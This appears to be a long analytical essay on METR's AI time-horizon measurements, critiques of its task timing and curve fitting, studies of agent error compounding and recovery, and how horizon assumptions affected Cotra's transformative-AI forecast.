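Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 27-hour horizon is closer to three and a half eight-hour days, and a model succeeds on tasks of that length only about half the time. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR had good reason to use estimates, because timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take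 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. But relying on them makes task length least certain for the longest tasks, where it matters most for measuring the newest models.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, but METR's staff considered none useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

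Models improved somewhat on the design task. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Evidently a design could come close to the bar, or just pass it, and still not be something a researcher would want to use. There are only a few such tasks, and people have to grade them, so the improvement doesn't yield a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models did worse on them and thought they needed much more study.

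The weakness is unsurprising, since developers train agents mostly on work that a program can grade. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then experts may disagree. The update therefore leaves open how far the fast growth on checkable tasks carries over to work with slow or disputed feedback.

### Few long tasks and a sensitive curve

In January 2026 METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's horizon considerably. When METR left out the tasks publicly available online, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

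One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen those tasks in training. Witkin had already raised this concern about the original suite in *Against the METR graph*. He checked families of tasks and estimated that almost two-thirds of the mid-length tasks were at some risk of having appeared in training data, and that about a third had public solutions. METR's later count for the enlarged suite was lower, at 28 of 157. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

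Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the long AI research problems. Opus 4.5 failed one of them every time and passed three others in half its attempts or fewer, while Opus 4.6 passed each of the four at least 86% of the time. METR noted that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of optimisation problem, and suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate. Removing the public tasks changed most other models' horizons by only 5–10%. Contamination may have raised some scores, but this comparison gives little reason to think it produced the overall trend.

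In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A curve can also be too shallow because a model sometimes fails very easy tasks. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so a failure on a one-minute task can affect the estimate for a ten-hour one. When METR refitted Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones.

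METR tried about a dozen other curves, and reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the human times probably matter about as much. METR found that roughly 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. A rough correction for this lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

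Most of these adjustments lower the estimate, so 12 hours is probably somewhat generous for Opus 4.6. METR responds that the adjusted estimates generally stay within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. That is a reasonable defence of the intervals, but a weaker one of the single figures that most people quote.

### Who the agents are compared with

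Witkin's main objection concerns the people METR timed. The original suite had about three timed human successes for each mid-length task, and METR recruited most of the people through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slow work, since most people couldn't count on winning the speed bonus.

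His best evidence is METR's own comparison, in which its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired on problems from METR's own software. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 12-hour task could take someone who knew the software well between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

METR acknowledges that its human task times are longer than an experienced employee would need. It compares agents with a new hire or a freelance contractor because the agents also start without knowing the project. This is a fair way to compare ability, but it makes the horizon a poor guide to how much work an agent would save a company whose staff already know the code.

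*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. If a skilled person gives up on a task after five hours, the task probably takes that person more than five hours, but METR's average excludes the attempt. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

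Witkin also objected that METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact, and expected intervals for those times to be enormous. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including this uncertainty widened the intervals for the models' horizons by only 14%, because random errors on different tasks partly cancel. Errors common to all the tasks don't cancel, so if the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than the right comparison group by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

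The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every recorded human time were double the true one, every horizon would be doubled too, but the ratio between an early model's horizon and a later one's would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors may not be proportionally equal at every task length. Experts couldn't do very short tasks much faster, but they might do the longest ones in a fraction of the recorded time, which would make the real growth slower than it looks.

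In the table, the horizon grows from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every four and a half months. If the short times are right but the 12 hours should be 4, growth over the whole period was only somewhat slower, with a doubling time of about five and three-quarter months. The same error matters much more over the last year of that period. Growth from one hour to 12 means doubling every three months or slightly more, while growth from one hour to 4 means doubling about every six.

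Even with a large error of this kind, the long-run growth would remain, but the speed-up in 2025 might disappear. In the note on misreadings, METR credits the same concern to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility, which nobody outside METR can yet test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would be faster than measured.

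Witkin's objections mostly affect the level of the horizons, and the horizons have grown by more than four orders of magnitude since 2019, so his conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" goes too far. He is right that a particular number of hours doesn't describe what people in general can do in that time. A reader who replied to his article suggested a more useful test, in which critics predict how much the times would change with a different group of people and someone then measures the change.

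### Whether every tenfold increase is equally hard

METR's method assumes that doubling a task's human time always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, they estimated how difficult each task was for the AIs and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time, with the same shape for all the AIs. Their curve predicted results they had left out of the fitting better than METR's method did.

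Task difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The way METR timed people may partly explain this. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so two such tasks can differ in recorded length without differing much in difficulty.

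Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4's release in 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in their horizons over those two years probably overstates how much they improved. The same problem doesn't explain the later growth, from one hour to 12 in about a year, because difficulty does rise with length for those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The fitting method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so it doesn't build in steady growth over time.

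### From test tasks to ordinary work

An agent with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily run unattended for 27 hours or be trusted with every shorter task. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

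The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of the models' poor vision. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons in other fields grew at broadly similar exponential rates, which is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to programming. But although the price of a freelance programming job ought to reflect how long it takes, OpenAI found no relation between price and a model's success, a result METR's author still can't explain.

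Even within software, the test tasks are tidier than most jobs. The agent doesn't have to work with other people, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and nothing in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. Witkin notes that when METR sorted its original tasks by how closely they resembled messy real work, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is out of date, since it covers only models up to early 2025. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked part of it.

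METR can't easily remove this bias, because any task that a program can grade could also be used for training. To avoid overestimating what agents can do in real work, METR would have to build automatically graded tasks that are more realistic than the ones developers train on, and developers have far more money to build such tasks.

Data from inside AI companies suggests a large gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work its employees gave them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long real tasks could be before models' success rate fell below 80%. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's METR-based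 estimates for the same models were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

Naam derived those longer figures from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, not from METR measurements, and he acknowledges objections to using the index this way. He also lists the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. Suppose that a model's success falls with task length as GPT-5's did, and that 10% of the requests it gets are impossible because they lack necessary information. To pass 80% of all requests, it must pass 89% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon by more than half. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to less than a fifth of its original length. At 19%, it falls about fortyfold, which is as large as the gaps Naam reports.

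The company figures are still a reason not to treat a model's horizon on METR's suite as the length of job that an employee can safely give it. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than estimates based on METR's trend. A constant share of impossible tasks would explain a short horizon more easily than it would explain slow growth, although four months at one company is a short record. To separate the effect of length from the effect of unclear or impossible requests, the companies would need to publish success rates for tasks that people had confirmed were possible.

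## How fewer errors and better recovery lengthen tasks

An agent that makes fewer mistakes, or corrects more of them, can complete longer tasks even if it was trained only on short ones. This is probably one reason horizons grew so fast while training stayed affordable.

### When every error is fatal

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

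50% length = ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on single steps, but it increases the length of task the agent can manage from 69 steps to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made up of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the length doubles at the same intervals.

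Developers can lower the error rate by training on short tasks, but only up to a point. An agent with p = 99.9% completes a ten-step task 99% of the time. If it makes 16 attempts at each task, as in Xiaomi's training, all 16 succeed on about 85% of tasks, and the model learns nothing from those tasks. To find the remaining mistakes efficiently, the developer needs longer or harder tasks. Training tasks can therefore be much shorter than the tasks an agent can complete, but they probably have to get longer as the agent improves.

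### A half-life for agents

Real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length by the time a person would need to complete it. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The chance of success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one working day would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

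Ord fitted constant-failure-rate curves to METR's results for six agents. They fit about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he didn't make a formal statistical comparison. If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. The published version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so success on these tasks drops to 80% at shorter task lengths than a constant failure rate predicts.

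Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

The results for the people METR timed did not fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

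In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for agents too. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^((t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k = 1 gives Ord's original model. The best-fitting value of k was below 1 for every AI model and typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer AI models failed less often at every task length, but had about the same k as older ones.

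With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 6% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 0.1%. But it does worse on short tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon falls from ten minutes to less than 40 seconds. METR's curve fits the data about equally well but can give a 99% horizon 20 times longer, so Ord concluded that horizons at high reliability are very uncertain.

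Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that k < 1 in curves like these can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task, because the curves combine tasks of different difficulty. For example, suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that gave 36% at eight hours would give 13% at 16. The decline slows because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

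Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding in one attempt at a two-hour task, even if the rate varies between tasks. If the rate falls as a task goes on, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is less likely than succeeding once at the two-hour task.

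Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. For five leading models on METR's older suite, the rate seemed to rise. On the newer suite, the evidence for a rise disappears when the analysis uses only tasks for which METR had timed people. The test assumes that attempts are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that keeps going. An apparent rise might mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

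Repeated attempts also show a limit of the per-step model. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts gave the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Random slips would produce more mixed results. An agent that fails a task every time probably lacks an ability the task requires, and a slightly lower error rate on the other steps won't help. So horizons must have grown partly because agents learned to do things they previously couldn't do at all.

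### Errors that cause more errors

The formula also assumes that p is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that a model could fail only in carrying it out. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

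All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models lasted longer, even though the small ones had all the knowledge the task required. Accuracy also fell as the run went on, so assuming a constant per-step accuracy p was too optimistic.

The researchers considered two explanations: the models struggled as the conversation grew longer, or their own earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate the two, they rewrote the conversation before turn 100, giving some models a perfect record and others a record with a chosen share of wrong totals. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, so length alone no longer hurt them much. But the more mistakes the record contained, the more new mistakes they made. This is probably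 because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same pattern, and a text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3's reasoning versions were about as accurate when the earlier answers in their record were all wrong as when they were all correct. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. When adding up a long list, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's suite was still only a few hours, so simple execution probably did not limit it there.

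Two studies from 2026 repeated parts of this work with other tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, mostly from 2024, on tasks of varying length. The pⁿ curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

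The formula predicted poorly on the task most like real agent work, in which the agent followed a hidden chain and could find each link only by inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the chains with eight links. At a constant error rate, it would have completed 76% of the chains with 16 links, but it completed 13%.

The two studies got opposite results from a common remedy, shortening the model's record of earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues got longer runs by deleting all but the latest turns, which removed old mistakes from the model's context. In Mittal's tests, shortening the record made performance fall faster. In Sinha's task, the running total contains everything the model needs for the next sum, so deleting the rest does no harm, but agents on other tasks may need to see how they reached their current state.

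In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested what happens after a single error. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, numbered a series of records as it processed them and made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the number in one of the model's answers to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

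Newer and larger models still have related problems. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on long data analyses and found that 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's were of types specific to long tasks. The largest group came from agents carrying wrong intermediate results into later work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored lower as the number of stages grew. Some versions fell to about a fifth of their short-task scores by 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding program, so the software around the model also affected the results.

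### When agents repair their mistakes

An error need not be fatal if the agent notices it in time. Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm. The chance that a step ruins the attempt is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and for small values of that product

50% length ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

The table shows the effect for an agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps. It excludes the extra steps needed to fix those errors.

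| Share of errors repaired | 50% length |
|---|---|
| None | 69 steps |
| 50% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 6,931 steps |
| All | No limit |

Repairing 90% of errors lengthens tasks as much as making 90% fewer errors. The two improvements multiply, so an agent that halves both its error rate and the share of errors it fails to repair can do tasks four times as long.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents repair their errors. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at computer and web tasks. On tasks in ordinary desktop and browser applications, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Half of the repairs on these tasks took two steps or fewer, but the longest took 78.

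By their counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 1.9 errors per attempt and Sonnet 4.5 made 1.0. Unrepaired errors fell by a factor of three, from about 1.05 per attempt to 0.35. Making fewer errors accounted for a factor of 1.9 in that drop, and repairing more of them accounted for almost as much, a factor of 1.6.

Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some and 21% when they repaired none. One unrepaired error therefore lowered the success rate about as much as several did, consistent with the model's assumption. But about a fifth of attempts with unrepaired errors still succeeded, so some errors were harmless.

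### Could growth be faster than exponential?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering) that an agent able to keep noticing and fixing its mistakes has no maximum task length, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the one before. Suppose an agent makes errors in 1% of steps, and the share it repairs rises from 50% by ten percentage points a year. The task length at which it succeeds half the time grows from 138 steps to 173, 231, 346 and 693, a proportionally larger increase each year. In the fifth year the agent repairs every error, and the length becomes unlimited.

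The argument depends on the repaired share reaching 100%, or coming very close, within a limited time. If the unrepaired share only halves each year, task length doubles each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If 1% of errors are impossible to repair, better recovery cannot lengthen tasks more than a hundredfold. To go beyond that, the agent would have to make fewer of those errors.

Repairs also take work, and the agent can make new mistakes during them. If it makes errors in 1% of steps and each repair takes 20 steps, repairing every error adds about a quarter to the work the task itself requires. If each repair takes 100 steps, the agent makes one new error per repair on average, and the work may never end.

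People don't fit the argument well. They are presumably better than current agents at noticing when a project has gone wrong, yet the people METR timed still failed more often on longer tasks. METR's overall trend doesn't clearly show the effect either, since the doubling time it reported in November 2026 was no shorter than January's. Neither point rules out faster-than-exponential growth. People give up for reasons that have little to do with ability, and METR's suite may contain too few tasks on which an agent can check its own work.

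The 50% horizon can also become unlimited while agents remain unreliable. Suppose an agent can recover from any mistake on 60% of tasks at every length, and fails quickly on the other 40%. It has no finite 50% horizon, because it succeeds at least 60% of the time however long the tasks are, but its 90% horizon may be minutes. A very steep rise in the 50% horizon might just mean that agents can now recover from their mistakes on more than half of tasks.

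### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt thought the steep rise had already begun for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that the best public models of March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, given a budget of about what it would cost to pay a person. This was about 20 times their horizon on tasks like METR's, where he had previously expected a factor of about four, and he thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. He put the 90% horizon far lower, and expected it to be closer to hours or days than to months even at the end of 2026.

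His evidence came partly from other people's demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself, and partly from his own trials. He built a program to coordinate several agents and set them to work on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions on what to aim for, how to measure progress and which tools to use.

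The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had low-quality code.

The agents did less well when they needed good ideas. On an AI research task that involved improving something experts had already optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, chose poorly between ideas and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. On fairly straightforward safety research, they could complete tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Greenblatt partly made up for their poor judgment by having them do the work more thoroughly than a person would.

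The agents' mistakes were often obvious even to people who knew little about the project. They worked on the wrong things, lost sight of the larger goal and stopped before trying any serious improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. Greenblatt had to remind the agents what mattered most, tell them to continue and ask them to tidy their code, even when the original instructions already covered this. He thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot.

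The agents could keep testing their work, so these mistakes did not ruin the software projects. An agent can write many tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this until the budget runs out. If some of the tests are wrong, other agents can write more. In the recovery model, tests that are easy to write and run raise r because they reveal errors the agent would otherwise have missed.

Greenblatt argued that checkability helps in two ways. Developers can reward the right results automatically during training, and agents can find their own mistakes while they work. Some tasks have only the first advantage, because developers can grade the result in a way the agent can't. Greenblatt thought agents' performance on these tasks was much closer to their performance on tasks that are hard for anyone to check than to their performance on fully checkable ones. This would explain how agents could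 do so much better on his projects than on METR's suite, even though a program also grades METR's suite. He attributed most of the difference to the kind of task, and less to his coordinating program.

The estimate of a month to several years is much less certain than METR's figures. Greenblatt didn't say what the two projects were, and nobody had timed people on them. The agents did months of useful work on projects that might take many years, which isn't the same as completing tasks that take months. Large software projects also contain many small jobs that people could divide up, so they don't count in full towards METR's time horizon. His trials are good evidence that agents can keep making progress for a very long time when they have good tests, but weaker evidence for any particular horizon.

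### Errors that are hard to see or costly to undo

Both advantages of quick checks disappear when a mistake only becomes apparent months later, as in the tasks that worried Cotra most. Several studies have tested how well agents handle errors that are hard to detect.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied agent errors that produced no error message, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They recreated the situation immediately after each error and let 12 models continue from there. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, repaired the error and met all the other requirements, including finishing the task, in 16% of cases. When it was given an explanation of the error and advice on how to fix it, it succeeded in 27%. For most models, being told only that something had gone wrong, or even where, made almost no difference.

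These rates are much lower than those Duan and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. SecondChance included only errors that were still there to repair and needed more than a local fix. It also usually made a model take over from another model. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to undo. They had a working fix for 57, but no model ever repaired 12 of those. In nine of the 30 sequences they analysed step by step, the error itself had made recovery impossible. Careful checking afterwards can't undo such errors, so an agent has to avoid making them.

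A successful result can also hide the damage. In one of the three test environments, 40 of the 84 attempts that passed the original task's tests left the error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. An agent that works until its tests pass would also have stopped without fixing these errors.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found a similar difference between visible and hidden errors. Changing how an agent receives error messages raised success by 10 to 14 percentage points on tasks with explicit errors, but they measured no gain on a set of tasks that also included silent data corruption.

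More thinking at the time of a decision may not help either. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two ways to continue a long project, and found that they did worse the later the consequences appeared. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest did not improve its accuracy, which fell by 0.2 percentage points. The models reasoned longest about the choices they most often got wrong, probably because the evidence they needed would appear only in later work.

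## How much the horizon assumption distorted the forecasts

Cotra's 2020 median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the date could still prove right, but most forecasters now expect one much sooner. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported in February 2026 that current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and judged Cotra's date about twenty years too late. He blamed her estimates of how fast computing power and algorithms would improve, and thought the horizon assumption hardly mattered. The evidence supports him on computing power and algorithms, but his argument about horizons is weaker, partly because he treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's effective horizon.

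### Faster growth than Cotra expected

Forecasts like Cotra's predict when "effective compute" will reach the amount that training requires. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if researchers halve the computation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Using figures from Epoch AI, Alexander estimates that effective compute for the largest training runs grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, with physical computation growing by a factor of 3.6 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0. He says Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of only 3.6 a year.

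That last figure, 3.6, may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for physical computation alone. The 2025 analysis he relies on gives about 2.5 for Davidson's model. Actual growth was much faster, whichever figure is right.

Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. This underestimate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Some of the rest of the gap comes from the growing length of training runs, which she left out.

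Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of AlexNet, a 2012 program for classifying images. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but had no transformative model to improve. According to Alexander, later research found that the speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Even without Cotra's adjustment, a 16-month halving time would have meant that algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.7 times a year.

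Other estimates support the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5 times a year by comparing two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Cotra's model also used a single path for algorithmic progress rather than a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said in a later analysis that Alexander quotes that this made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median, even though Cotra had let the horizon vary by nine orders of magnitude.

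### How many years a longer horizon added

How much a horizon assumption shifts the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table shows how long it would take for the largest training runs to reach the median requirement in each of Cotra's three cases, starting from Alexander's figure of about 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
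|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year | 14 years | 21 years | 27 years |
| 10.7 times a year | 8 years | 11 years | 15 years |

The largest run meets the medium requirement in about 2031 at the faster rate and in about 2041 at the slower one, which is still a decade before Cotra's median. The remaining difference seems to come mainly from her assumption that spending would eventually hit a ceiling. After that, effective compute would grow only through cheaper chips and better algorithms, doubling about every 15 months. At that pace, a thousandfold longer horizon would delay the date by more than twelve years, compared with only three when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

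Alexander's main argument that horizons didn't matter is that the long and short cases cancel out. The forecast barely changes if one keeps only the medium case, which he finds the most plausible. This shows that averaging the cases did little harm, but not that the medium case was right. A forecast using only the short case would have given a date around 2040.

He also argues that the differences between the horizon cases are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude of compute that AI has to gain. But neighbouring cases are about three orders of magnitude apart, which is a quarter of the total. These differences look unimportant only because growth turned out to be so fast.

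Suppose the short case is correct. Correcting the horizon first moves Cotra's date from 2052 to about 2040, and correcting the growth rate then moves it to about 2028. In the opposite order, the growth rate accounts for 21 years of the change and the horizon for three. So the horizon assumption accounts for between three and twelve years of a 24-year error. If the medium case is correct, it accounts for almost none. We can't tell which case is correct until someone trains a transformative model, or at least gets much closer to one.

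The distinction between the two corrections depends partly on how a forecaster classifies progress. If researchers discover how to teach a long task with fewer long attempts, the forecaster can count this as a shorter effective horizon or as a better algorithm. Counting it as both would make the forecast too early.

### What the 2025 update changed

Alexander writes that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. He takes this from a 2025 report card on the model, whose author he calls John Crox. The report card does give a date of about 2030, but that result reflects changes to more than the growth rates.

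Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy modelled the transition from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Davidson guessed that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the model, the transition took a median of three years, partly because AI helped to develop its successors. The original model forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040.

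The report card first raised the annual growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, using slightly different Epoch figures from Alexander's. This moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the effective compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of 5,000, moved the date to 2032 by itself. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. The figure of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, whose dates ranged from 2026 to 2035.

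The lower requirement came from a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The report card estimated those systems' effective compute and used Davidson's model to work out how much more a system would need to do everything. It didn't measure an effective horizon, but the update moved the requirement from between Cotra's medium and long cases to between her short and medium cases, much as a large cut in the horizon would have.

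This weakens Alexander's conclusion that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the 2020 forecast very close to today's dates. In the analysis he cites, faster growth accounted for about half of the change. The other half came from lowering the estimate of how much training the job requires, and the horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty in that estimate. However, the guess of 2.5% is very uncertain, and the report card gives 1% and 10% as plausible alternatives.

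### Other explanations of the late date

An online reply to Alexander argued that the problem was the method of multiplying several rough guesses. This can give a useful answer if each guess is within a factor of two or so, because some of the errors cancel. It fails if one guess is unrelated to the quantity it is meant to represent, and averaging that guess with others can hide the failure. The reply's main example is the evolution estimate, most of which is computation by nematode worms.

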